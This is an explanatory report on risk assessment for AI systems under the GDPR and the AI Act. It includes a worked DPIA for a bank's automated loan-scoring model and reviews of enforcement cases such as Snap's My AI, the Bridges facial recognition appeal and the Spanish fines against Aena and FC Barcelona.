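> This analysis covers home loan decisions from 1 April 2028 to 31 March 2029. It covers each application from the online form through the decision letter to the deletion of the application record, including the data we buy from a credit agency. It excludes the agency's own calculations, which we cannot inspect, though we assess their effects on our applicants. It also excludes the accounts of people who receive a loan, which have their own DPIA.

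It then lists eight assets with their existing controls.

| Asset | Existing control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model and its 6% limit | Only two named engineers can change them | Change log |
| Application database, with one year of records | Two-step login, encryption, alarm on bulk copying | In a test attack, the alarm went off within a day |
| Credit agency's data | Automatic match of name and date of birth | 3 mismatches in 1,000 sampled files |
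| Supplier's training and test data | None at the bank | Supplier's report, with error rates for thin files |
| Online form | Blocks impossible entries | Tests with faulty entries |
| Refusal letter | States the result and a phone number | None on what applicants understand |
| Loan officers | Applicants can ask an officer to decide again | Still a plan, because the process is new |
| Decision log | Records each score and the model version | Staff reproduced 100 sampled decisions |

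The controls on the database affect the likelihood of a leak. The security team found ten leaks in ten years of records from 50 similar lenders, which is 10 in 500 lender-years, or 2% a year. Those lenders had similar logins, encryption and alarms, so the 2% already reflects the effect of these controls and the bank can't lower it further because of them.

### Two court rulings on credit scores

Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) affect how the bank may refuse people credit and what it must tell them. Both concern automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

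The CJEU's 2023 judgment in *Case C‑634/21*, known as *SCHUFA*, concerned a German credit agency of that name. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency wouldn't owe applicants an explanation, and the lender generally couldn't give one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

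The bank in this example refuses people automatically, so Article 22 would apply even without *SCHUFA*. The ruling matters if the bank tries to avoid the article by having an officer click "confirm" on each refusal. If the officer follows the score almost every time, the score still determines the result. The bank would therefore be unwise to rely on the argument that the Court was closing a gap that arises when one company scores and another decides, and that *SCHUFA* doesn't cover a bank that does both.

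*SCHUFA* may also apply to the credit agency if the agency's score largely determines the result of the bank's model. The bank's contract with the agency should entitle the bank to the reasons behind the score.

The CJEU reads Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The prohibition has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, applicants must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The bank relies on the contract exception, so it has to show why it needs automatic refusals when its officers currently make the decisions. This is a question of law, and the bank makes the answer a condition of launch instead of scoring it as a risk.

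The other judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), concerns what an explanation must contain. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the case, describes how a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

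The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted the company to disclose its formula, among other things. The Court said that a complex formula, or a description of every step, isn't an adequate explanation because it is neither concise nor intelligible. The person has to be able to see which of their data the company used, and the complexity of the system doesn't relieve the company of its duty to explain. For profiling of this kind, it may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

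If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests. The bank's contract with its supplier therefore has to allow this disclosure.

### The acceptance criteria

The bank adopts its criteria before it sees the supplier's test results:

> We adopted these criteria on 14 January 2028. We rank risks by severity, then by the number of people we expect each to harm in a year. We may leave severity 1 risks as they are. The rate of wrongful refusals may be at most 3 percentage points higher for people with thin files than for people with full files, which is the gap today. Neither group may do worse than today. We expect leaks to expose the identifiable records of no more than 500 people a year on average. Every refused applicant gets an explanation that they can use to contest the decision.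 No measure against one risk may cause severe harm (3 or 4) to more than 20 people a year. If tests or trials give us a range for a severe harm, the worst value in that range must meet the limit. We treat a risk above its limit as high. If we cannot reduce it, we consult the data protection authority or do not launch. We never accept unlawful discrimination.

Today's gap is an imperfect limit because the present process may itself be unfair to migrants, but using it prevents the bank from choosing a limit to suit the model. With 4,000 applicants in the group, a gap of 3 percentage points means 120 extra wrongful refusals a year.

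### Three risk statements

The bank's full register would have more rows, including one for all wrongful refusals together. These three are enough to show the method:

In its first year, the model may wrongly refuse creditworthy applicants with thin credit files more often than others, because the training data contain few people with such files. These applicants, many of them recent migrants, would lose the chance to buy a home. An intruder could also copy the income, debts and identity documents of 50,000 applicants at once, because the database keeps application records for a year. Those applicants would face attempted fraud and the exposure of their finances. Finally, refused applicants may not learn which data counted against them, because the model combines many factors and the refusal letter states only the result. Those refused because of a wrong entry could not correct it and would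 lose the loan.

Unexplained refusals could also hide other errors. The EDPS treats interpretability and explainability as conditions for complying with all the other provisions its guidance covers.

### Scoring and ranking the risks

On the CNIL's scale, the refusal of a home loan has severity 3, whether the refusal is unequal or unexplained. The bank gives the leak severity 2 because most people can overcome attempted fraud with some difficulty. A leaked address could be fatal for someone hiding from a violent former partner, so the bank keeps these people's addresses out of the database and gives that risk its own row.

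The expected numbers of people harmed each year are:

- Unequal refusals: 4,000 × (14% − 8%) = 240.
- Leak: 2% × 50,000 = 1,000.
- Unexplained refusals: if a wrong entry tips the result in 1% of the 10,000 refusals, 100.

The last figure overlaps with the wrongful refusals in the first table, so the bank doesn't add the rows together.

| Risk | Severity | People a year | Weighted, if a lost loan counts as five leaked records |
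|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal refusals | 3 | 240 | 1,200 |
| Leak | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unexplained refusals | 3 | 100 | 500 |

The leak ranks first by head count, with 1,000 people affected against 240 for unequal refusals. If one wrongful refusal is as bad as five leaked records, unequal refusals rank first, with 1,200 against 1,000. The order changes when a refusal is weighted at 1,000 / 240, or about 4.2, leaked records. The bank only needs to decide whether the weight is above or below 4.2, and a panel of applicants could help it do so. Multiplying by the severity levels instead would keep the leak first, with 2,000 against 720, because on those levels a wrongly refused home loan is only one and a half times as bad as a leaked record.

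The averages also don't show how the harms differ in timing. The 240 extra refusals happen every year. A leak happens in about one year out of 50 and then affects 50,000 people. The chance of at least one leak in ten years is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

Severity-first screening does not require the bank to choose a weight. The bank sets the cut-off at severity 2, because a cut-off at 3 would limit detailed study to the two kinds of refusal and exclude the leak, which could harm many people and is cheap to remedy. This keeps all three risks in the analysis, with unequal refusals ranked first, unexplained refusals second and the leak third.

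The ranking also depends on counting only the extra refusals. If the bank counted all 3,440 wrongful refusals, they would outrank the leak even by head count. The row for unequal refusals measures unfairness between the groups, and the row for all wrongful refusals measures the model's accuracy.

Before risk treatment, the model fails the criteria. The gap is 6 points when the criteria allow 3, people with thin credit files do worse than they do today, the leak is twice its limit, and refused applicants get no explanation.

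### Reviewing refusals of people with thin files

The best remedy for unequal refusals would be a model trained on more people with thin files, but the supplier can't deliver one before 2029. Until then, a loan officer will review every automatic refusal of an applicant with a thin file and may overrule it. The system makes about 900 such refusals a year, of which 560 are wrong. At half an hour each, the reviews will take 450 hours a year, or roughly a quarter of a full-time job.

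The bank tested this on 900 old applications that the model would have refused. Officers approved 160 of the 560 people who had repaid their loans, leaving 400 wrongful refusals and lowering the wrongful refusal rate from 14% to 10%. The excess falls from 240 to 80, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60 to 100, which is entirely below the limit of 120.

The reviews create a new risk. In the trial, officers also approved 10 of the 340 people who had fallen behind with repayments. A family that can't repay a home loan may lose the home and still owe money, so the bank gives this risk severity 4. It expects 10 such cases a year, with an interval of about 5 to 18. Severity-first ranking puts this risk at the top of the register. The bank will call each of these borrowers after a first missed payment, while it can still change the repayment plan, but it won't lower the risk score until it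 has evidence that the calls work.

Applicants with full files get no automatic review. The model refuses about 9,100 of them, and reviewing those refusals would take another 4,550 hours. These applicants can still ask for human intervention, and the bank has to tell them so.

### Could the gap be unlawful discrimination?

A thin credit file isn't a protected characteristic, but ethnic origin is. If the model puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage, this may be indirect discrimination unless the bank can justify it as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

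The bank starts with the years of residence that applicants enter on the form. Among people with thin files, the model wrongly refuses recent migrants and lifelong residents at the same rate, 14%. But migrants are far more likely to have a thin file, so the bank still has to show that it has no fairer way to judge such files.

If the bank needs data on ethnic origin, it may be able to rely on Article 4a(2) of the AI Act, which the July 2026 amendment added. The text on EUR-Lex allows deployers to process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, and only if they cannot do so effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. No other party may have access to the data, so the bank would have to run the test itself and send the supplier only the results. It would also have to delete the data once it had corrected the bias or the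 retention period had ended, whichever came first.

Permission to test for bias doesn't let the bank use ethnic origin in its decisions. Article 22(4) of the GDPR allows automated decisions to use sensitive data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and requires suitable safeguards in either case.

### Keeping records for three months

The bank will delete application records from the scoring database after three months instead of twelve. The database will then hold about 12,500 records at any time. The chance of a leak is still 2%, so the expected number of people exposed falls to 2% × 12,500 = 250 a year. The bank also has to delete the records from its backups, or the other 37,500 could still be stolen.

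Deleting data earlier makes it harder to investigate a complaint that arrives after five months. The AI Act also requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the system-generated logs they control for at least six months. The bank therefore keeps a separate decision log for six months. It contains the score, the model version and the main factors in broad bands, but no names or documents.

This log is a new target for thieves and holds about 25,000 entries at any time. With the same 2% yearly chance of a leak, the expected exposure is 500 entries a year. To identify the people in the log, a thief would normally also need the key that links entries to them. The bank stores that key elsewhere, so it rates the severity of this risk as 1.

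### Explaining each refusal

The new refusal letter explains the result and shows what would have changed it. For example:

> We refused your application because our model estimated a 9% chance that you would fall three months behind with repayments. Our limit is 6%. A missed payment on 3 May 2027 and your short credit history counted most against you. Without the missed payment, the model would have approved your loan. If our record of that payment is wrong, you can send us proof. You can also give us your view and ask a loan officer to decide again.

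The bank tested the letter on 50 volunteers, each of whom received a fictional credit file with one wrong entry. Forty of them (80%) found the error. If real applicants do as well, the expected number who lose a loan because they can't correct an error falls from 100 a year to 20.

A clear explanation can still be false, and a false explanation would be worse than a vague one because applicants might act on it. Many explanation tools only approximate the model, so before sending a letter, the bank removes the missed payment from the application and runs the model again. If the model still refuses the loan, an officer corrects the letter. The bank can run this test automatically for all 10,000 refusals. The test shows that the stated change would have worked on that day, but it can't guarantee the result of a later application.

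### The decision and the monitoring thresholds

With these measures, every risk is within its limit. The wrongful refusal rate falls from today's 9% to 8% for people with full files, and from 12% to 10% for people with thin files. Under its own criteria, the bank doesn't have to consult the data protection authority. The authority might still regard 80 extra wrongful refusals a year as a high risk, since the GDPR doesn't define where high risk begins.

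In the EDPB template, the managing director chooses "conditionally approved" and sets four conditions:

- The bank's lawyers confirm in writing that an exception to Article 22 applies and that the treatment of thin files isn't unlawful discrimination.
- The loan officers have 450 hours a year for reviews and the authority to overrule the model.
- A test shows that deletion after three months also works in the backups.
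- The automatic check of refusal letters is running.

After the launch, the bank can't directly observe wrongful refusals, because the people it refuses have no loan to repay. It monitors the following figures instead.

| What the bank measures | Expected | Triggers a review |
|---|---|---|
| Thin-file refusals that officers overrule | About 42 of 225 a quarter | 32 or fewer |
| Thin-file refusals | 225 a quarter | More than 300 |
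| Borrowers approved on review who fall three months behind | 10 of a year's 170 | More than 18 |
| Age of the oldest application record | 3 months | More than 100 days |
| Refusals that officers reverse after a complaint | 10% | More than 20% in a quarter |

If officers work as they did in the trial, the threshold of 32 will cause a false alarm in about 4% of quarters. If they correct only half as many wrongful refusals, the threshold will trigger a review in about 98% of quarters. The officers would no longer have half an hour for each refusal if there were more than 300. The bank needs the figure on borrowers who fall behind because officers could otherwise meet their target by approving almost everyone.

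### The risk register

| Risk | Severity | People a year before | Measure | People a year after | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffordable loans after review (new) | 4 | 0 | Contact after a first missed payment | 10 (up to 18) | 20 |
| Unequal refusals | 3 | 240 | Officers review all thin-file refusals | 80 (up to 100) | 120 |
| Unexplained refusals | 3 | 100 | Letter with reasons, checked against the model | 20 | An explanation for everyone |
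| Leak of application records | 2 | 1,000 | Deletion after three months | 250 | 500 |
| Leak of the decision log (new) | 1 | 0 | No names; key stored elsewhere | 500 | None |

The DPIA and the FRIA both draw on the same register. In the template, the review and the letter also go in the row for Article 22, and the shorter retention period goes in the table that requires a justification for each period.

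### The assumption that could change the decision

The bank tests how robust the decision is by changing one assumption at a time and working out when a risk would exceed its limit.

| Assumption | Value used | Decision changes | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrongful thin-file refusals that officers correct | 29% | Below 21% | 14% to 32% |
| Thin-file error rate before review | 14% | Above 15.4% | 13% to 15% |
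| Share of rightful thin-file refusals that officers overrule | 3% | Above 5.9% | 1.6% to 5.3% |
| Yearly chance of a leak | 2% | Above 4% | 1% to 3% |
| Time before the bank notices an intruder | None | After 3 months | Up to 1 month |
| Weight of a lost loan against a leaked record | 5 | Never | 2 to 10 |

The weight affects only the order in which the bank deals with the risks, because each risk has its own limit. The time the bank takes to notice an intruder matters because someone who stays in the database can copy new records as they arrive, and shorter retention does not prevent that.

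The share of wrongful refusals that officers correct is the only estimate whose plausible range crosses its threshold. Officers corrected 29% in the trial, with a confidence interval of 25% to 32%, but they may well correct fewer in real reviews. All the applicants in the trial had got a loan somewhere, because the bank needed to know whether they had repaid it. The files of applicants whom every lender refuses are probably harder to judge. The officers also knew they were in a trial.

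If they correct only half as many wrongful refusals as in the trial, 80 instead of 160, then 480 remain. The rate for people with thin files is then 12%, the gap is 4 points, and the excess is 160 a year, so the model fails the criteria.

In that case the bank might want to use the model only for people with full files and let officers decide the rest as they do today. Nobody would be worse off, and 360 fewer people with full files would be wrongly refused each year. But this also fails the criteria, because the gap between the groups would still be 4 points (12% against 8%). The limit on the gap blocks an improvement for one group unless the other improves too. Some people would call that fair and others wasteful, and the bank should have discussed it before 14 January. If it changes the limit now, it would be fitting the criterion to the result. It can instead put the option to the data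 protection authority, with the figures for both groups, or wait for the retrained model.

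## What courts, regulators and studies have found in real assessments

Authorities and courts have checked several real risk analyses. They mostly examined whether the organisation had considered the right things and given reasons for its conclusions, and paid much less attention to its scales and formulas.

### Five assessments of Snap's chatbot

Snap, the US company behind the messaging app Snapchat, launched a chatbot called My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for all UK users on 19 April. When someone writes to My AI, Snap sends OpenAI the message, earlier messages, whether the user is under 18 and, if the user shares their location, their city. OpenAI's language model then writes the reply. If the message suggests that the user wants to buy something, Snap also sends it to Microsoft, which supplies an advertisement.

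The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined five DPIAs for this one feature (*Decision of the Information Commissioner*, 2024). The ICO applied the UK GDPR, the version of the regulation the UK kept after leaving the EU. That version requires the same four items in a DPIA.

Snap wrote its first DPIA for My AI three days before launch and three more by the end of May. In October 2023 the ICO provisionally found all four inadequate and proposed to stop Snap from processing UK users' data for My AI until it had a compliant DPIA. Snap submitted a fifth in November, and the ICO accepted it.

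| Required item | What the first four lacked | What the fifth contained |
|---|---|---|
| Description | How Snap used messages for advertising, how long it kept them, how many people used My AI, which sensitive data they shared | Each step of the data flow to OpenAI and Microsoft, retention periods, user numbers, types of sensitive data |
| Necessity and proportionality | How a chatbot differs from Snapchat's search function | Whether people tell a chatbot more than they tell a search engine |
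| Risks | Advertising to teenagers, sensitive data on a large scale, users who don't understand the technology | Seven general risks with reasons for each rating, and a separate analysis for users aged 13 to 17 |
| Measures | Anything specific to teenagers in the first two; an explanation of the policies that supposedly prevented tracking in all four | Measures for each risk, their expected effect, and the alternatives Snap rejected |

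Snap used the same rating words in the rejected versions of its DPIA and in the accepted one. In the first four versions, it rated the added risk to teenagers as "probable", "significant" and therefore "high". In the fifth, it gave the same three ratings to the risk that teenagers would see unsuitable content, including advertisements. Snap also gave reasons for its ratings in the fifth version, whereas the ICO called the risk assessment in the earlier ones "cursory".

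The missing user numbers also mattered. Snap told the ICO in May 2024 that about 14.5% of Snapchat's UK users were aged 13 to 17. In the seven weeks before My AI opened to everyone, about 35.5% of its daily users were in that age group. An assessor who relied on the age profile of the whole app would have underestimated the proportion of teenagers using My AI by more than half.

In its first three DPIAs, Snap also relied on a notice that told new users not to share confidential information with My AI. It then moved this instruction to a support page, which fewer people probably read, and did not record why. By then there was evidence that users were sharing sensitive data.

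All four early versions of Snap's risk assessment recorded the residual risk to teenagers as "high" and "accepted". On that basis, Snap should have consulted the ICO before the launch, but it hadn't. A senior executive later said in a signed witness statement that the real conclusion had been "medium" and that the team had copied a mistake from one version to the next. The ICO accepted this and so found no breach of the duty to consult, although it remarked that the error had survived four rounds of a process that Snap called rigorous. If Snap had written one sentence of reasons next to the rating, its own staff might have noticed the contradiction.

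In the accepted version, Snap used the optional matrix from the ICO's guidance. It rated both unsuitable content for teenagers and the risk from sensitive data as "probable" and "significant". The first came out as "high", but the second came out as "medium", both before and after the measures. This may be because "probable" referred in the second case to users sharing sensitive data, not to anyone misusing it. The ICO reported both results without commenting on the difference.

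The ICO also declined to endorse Snap's conclusions. For example, it made no finding on whether Snap could reasonably argue that people would be more cautious with a chatbot than with a search engine. It found that Snap had carried out and documented a proper assessment, but it did not find that My AI was safe. It also made no final finding of infringement about the first four versions of the assessment. In its closing statement, the ICO (2024) still called the investigation a "warning shot for industry".

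### A police assessment with the wrong legal premise

South Wales Police tested a facial recognition system called AFR Locate on crowds. The system extracted biometric data from live images of faces and compared it with a watchlist, according to *I spy with my automatic eye*, a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Ed Bridges, whose face the police had scanned, challenged the system's use in court with support from the campaign group Liberty. The police had carried out a DPIA under section 64 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, which applies much the same duty to law enforcement.

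In 2019 the High Court found that the DPIA complied with the law. The legal blog Panopticon said in *Key points from the Bridges facial recognition appeal* that it "just about passed muster". The ICO later quoted the High Court's test in the Snap decision. A controller must "exercise reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration", and it fails if its approach is demonstrably false or clearly lacking. This test leaves the controller plenty of discretion, because a court applying it doesn't substitute its own scores for the controller's.

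The Court of Appeal reversed the result in August 2020. It found no clear guidance on where the police could use the system or whom they could put on a watchlist, according to GDPR.Report's *Facial recognition technology used unlawfully by South Wales Police, court rules* (2020). The use of the system was therefore not "in accordance with the law", which the right to private life requires it to be. In the order that followed, *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the judges declared that "as a consequence" the DPIA did not comply with two provisions that require an assessment of the risks to people and the measures to address them.

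This DPIA missed a risk source, the officers' wide discretion, and better scoring would not have fixed that. It could have stated the risk this way: "Because no rule limits who goes on the watchlist, officers may add people whom they don't suspect of anything, and those people could face a stop by police in public." The obvious measure is a written rule about who may go on the list. The police could have found this threat by asking what an officer could do with the system while following every existing instruction.

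The Court of Appeal also found that the police had not taken reasonable steps to check the software for racial or gender bias. That finding came under a separate duty on public bodies to promote equality and wasn't the reason the DPIA failed, but an assessor would look for the same evidence in both cases. The court still considered the use of the system proportionate, so an organisation's assessment can fail even when the system's benefits justify its use.

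The ruling doesn't bind courts in the EU, but it shows that two courts can read the same document and reach opposite conclusions. They disagreed because the second court rejected a legal assumption that the first had accepted.

### Who has to prove that a measure was good enough

In 2019 intruders broke into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, and tax and social security data on millions of people appeared online. One of those people sued for compensation because she feared that someone would misuse her data (SCL, a technology law society, *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties*, 2023). The Bulgarian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the break-in alone proved that the agency's security had been inadequate.

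In December 2023, the Court ruled in case C-340/21 that judges can't infer from a break-in alone that the measures were inappropriate, as SCL's *CJEU rules that fear of a possible misuse of personal data* explains. Judges have to examine what the measures were, how the controller implemented them and whether they suited the risks of the processing. The controller must prove that they did. The Court added that well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage.

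The case concerned the security duty in Article 32 of the GDPR, not a DPIA or an AI system, but it affects how useful a risk register is in court. If a thief steals dictations from the hospital's hosting company and a patient sues, the hospital doesn't lose automatically, but it has to show that its protection suited the risk, without the patient having to show that the encryption was weak. A row that reads "likelihood: low" would hardly help. Dated test results, the reasons for the rating and a list of rejected measures with their costs would help much more, especially if the hospital recorded them before the theft.

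### Two Spanish decisions on facial recognition

The airport operator Aena let passengers at eight Spanish airports use facial recognition to pass checkpoints, drop off bags and board flights. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) fined it €10,043,002 (BOE, 2026) for breaching Article 35 of the GDPR and suspended the processing until Aena completes a compliant DPIA. The fine, which Enforcement Tracker dates to 6 November 2025, is the largest of the 1,071 Spanish fines in its database.

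Aena's assessment left out the risks to individuals and the less invasive alternatives, such as ordinary identity checks, according to Fox Rothschild's *10 Million EUR fine demonstrates scope of effort needed for DPIAs* (2025). The system stored facial patterns together with details from passengers' identity documents and boarding passes, more than staff had kept when they checked documents by hand. Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined 11M over biometric boarding program* adds that the AEPD saw privacy and security risks in the system's reliance on central storage.

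Aena acknowledged in January 2020 that the project was risky and consulted the AEPD twice, according to The Spanish Eye's *Spain suspends biometric processing inside all major airports* (2025). Consulting an authority evidently doesn't make up for an incomplete assessment.

Aena (2025) replies that it did carry out assessments before the programmes began, that passengers consented, that no data leaked, and that it will appeal. The dispute over the first point is about the quality of the assessments. The Majorca Daily Bulletin (2025) reports the objection as the lack of a *valid* assessment, although some summaries say that Aena did none beforehand. Aena's points about consent and leaks are weaker. Consent may give a controller a legal basis, but it doesn't remove the duty to assess the risk, and the absence of a leak doesn't prove that an assessment was good.

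PPC Land's *Spain's AENA receives €1.8 million fine for airport facial recognition failures* says that the AEPD criticised Aena for using the authority's own risk tool as its only method. If this is accurate, using an official tool may not be enough to ensure compliance. However, the article gets the size of the fine wrong, so the claim needs checking against the decision.

In the other decision, the AEPD fined the football club FC Barcelona €500,000, according to PPC Land's *Spain fines FC Barcelona €500,000 for failing biometric data protection assessment*. The club verified its members' identity by comparing a selfie with the photo on an identity document. Its DPIA listed "image (photograph)" among the data but not the biometric data that software derives from a face. Biometric data carries different risks from a photograph because software can use it to recognise the same person elsewhere.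 An assessor who doesn't list it is unlikely to find the threats to it. The AEPD also found that the club had not properly examined whether a less intrusive check would be enough.

### What providers and deployers told the EU's rights agency

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) asked organisations how they normally work, whereas enforcement cases cover organisations that attracted an authority's attention. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (FRA, 2025) draws on 38 interviews, held between summer 2024 and early 2025, with 11 providers, 10 deployers, 5 organisations that were both, and 12 experts. The interviews focused on Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, and on systems for asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits.

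None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. Their assessments concentrated on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Some also looked at discrimination, which FRA considers an improvement on its findings from 2020. Hardly anyone considered the rights most specific to their own field:

- In education, nobody mentioned the right to education.
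- In employment, nobody mentioned the right to engage in work.
- In law enforcement, nobody mentioned the presumption of innocence.
- In public benefits, nobody mentioned the right to social security.

One provider was developing software that identifies asylum seekers' dialects. Its interviewee saw no risk to the right to asylum, but later said that the result might influence the decision. An expert said that if the software gets the dialect wrong, officials will presume that the applicant is lying. A team that started from the harm, a wrongful refusal of asylum, would have found this risk quickly.

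Another system searches asylum hearings for information relevant to security. Its deployer passes reports to the security authorities but never hears back, so it can't learn from the authorities how often the software flags the wrong person. The deployer therefore lacks the most useful evidence for estimating likelihood.

Finding a problem didn't always lead to action. One organisation using AI in employment measured bias by age and gender, which raised awareness but led to no new safeguards. Many interviewees relied on human oversight to reduce risk. FRA warns against using it as the only safeguard. The experiment with recruiters and bankers supports that warning, since they followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice.

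The sample is small, and FRA doesn't present it as representative. Most of the AI Act's duties on these systems didn't apply at the time, and many interviewees were waiting for guidance, so practice may have improved since. The interviews are better evidence of which rights people overlook than of how common each fault is.

### How far assessors agree

FRA found that people who discussed the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk under the AI Act. Some gave reasons that have no basis in the Act's classification rules. One thought a system couldn't be high-risk because it processed no personal data, and another because existing measures had removed every risk. FRA doesn't report how often people disagreed, and it asked them about the legal classification, not about severity or likelihood.

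It also cites a 2023 study by appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI. The study classified more than 100 business systems under the draft Act and found 1% prohibited, 18% high-risk, 42% low-risk and 40% unclear (the total is 101% because of rounding). The large unclear group shows how hard the draft was to apply, but it doesn't measure disagreement between assessors. The final Act has since added the exemption in Article 6(3).

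Two other studies come closer to measuring agreement. The four raters in Schnitzer and colleagues' study agreed only partly, but they were sorting legal text, and scoring a system's risks probably requires more guesswork. The weather forecasters in Southeast Asia rated risks, and severity often influenced the likelihood they chose even though they had the probability as a number, which assessors of AI systems seldom have.

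An organisation can measure agreement among its own assessors fairly cheaply. Suppose two people at the hospital separately decide which of 40 threats need further measures. Each selects 10, and 6 threats appear on both lists. They agree on those 6 and on the 26 that neither selected, which is 32 of 40, or 80%. This sounds good, but two people who each picked 10 threats at random would agree on 62.5% on average (0.75² + 0.25²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

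(0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47

The assessors therefore achieved less than half of the possible improvement over chance agreement. For eight threats, one assessor would add further measures and the other would not. The hospital should find out why they disagreed on those eight. If they understood the event differently, the risk statement needs to be clearer, but if they judged the harm differently, the hospital may need to discuss it with patients.

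### Where the faults occur

The table sorts the main faults by the step at which they arose.

| Step | Fault | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the system | Missing types of data, uses or retention periods | Snap, FC Barcelona |
| Testing necessity | No proper comparison with a less intrusive method | Aena, FC Barcelona |
| Finding threats | Missing harms to particular people or rights | Snap, Aena, South Wales Police, FRA's interviews |
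| Scoring | Levels without reasons | Snap |
| Choosing measures | Measures that don't address the risk, or none at all | Snap, South Wales Police, FRA's interviews |
| Recording and updating | A wrong level copied four times; an unexplained change to a control | Snap |

The most common fault is leaving out a harm. This happens before anyone scores the risks, so a better scoring formula can't fix it. Kloza and colleagues also complain that DPIAs describe risks imprecisely, which points to the same early steps.

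Scoring may be less reliable than these findings indicate. An authority can easily prove that an assessment omits advertising to teenagers, but it would need its own evidence to prove that a "medium" should be a "high". Snap's fifth DPIA gives two different results for the same ratings, which suggests that some scoring faults go unchallenged.

### Does freedom of method help?

One reading of this evidence is that freedom of method lets an organisation fit its analysis to the system. Snap's accepted DPIA covers the risks that teenagers will rely on a chatbot for emotional support and that it will do their homework. A standard form for banks and hospitals would probably not have covered either. One expert told FRA that their organisation saves time by starting from 50 fundamental rights and dropping those irrelevant to a system's purpose and context. Neither the ICO nor the Court of Appeal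 condemned an assessment for using an unusual scale.

The less flattering reading is that the same freedom produces assessments that nobody can compare. Snap's "medium" rating can't be compared with another company's, and is hard to compare even with other "medium" ratings in the same document. Many of the organisations FRA interviewed used their freedom to assess only what they already knew, such as data security. This could be "risk hacking", but inexperience explains it at least as well.

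The evidence on how organisations search for threats better supports the first reading, and the evidence on how they report results better supports the second. Homework and asylum decisions call for different questions, but that doesn't justify leaving out the event, the period or the number of people behind a rating. A compulsory scale would solve only part of the problem. Snap used the ICO's matrix and still produced inconsistent levels, because a shared matrix doesn't specify what the likelihood refers to.

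None of these cases or studies measured whether one method leads to less harm than another. The ICO reviewed a document when it accepted the fifth DPIA, and FRA interviewed people about what they take into account, but neither counted how many people an AI system later harmed.

To test two methods directly, researchers could assign them at random to organisations with similar systems, then count serious incidents for a year. If 10% of systems had such an incident under the first method and 5% under the second, the researchers would need about 435 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A cheaper experiment would give assessors a description of one system with 20 known threats and compare how many they find with each method. This would measure detection rather than harm, but missing a threat is the most common fault in these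 cases.
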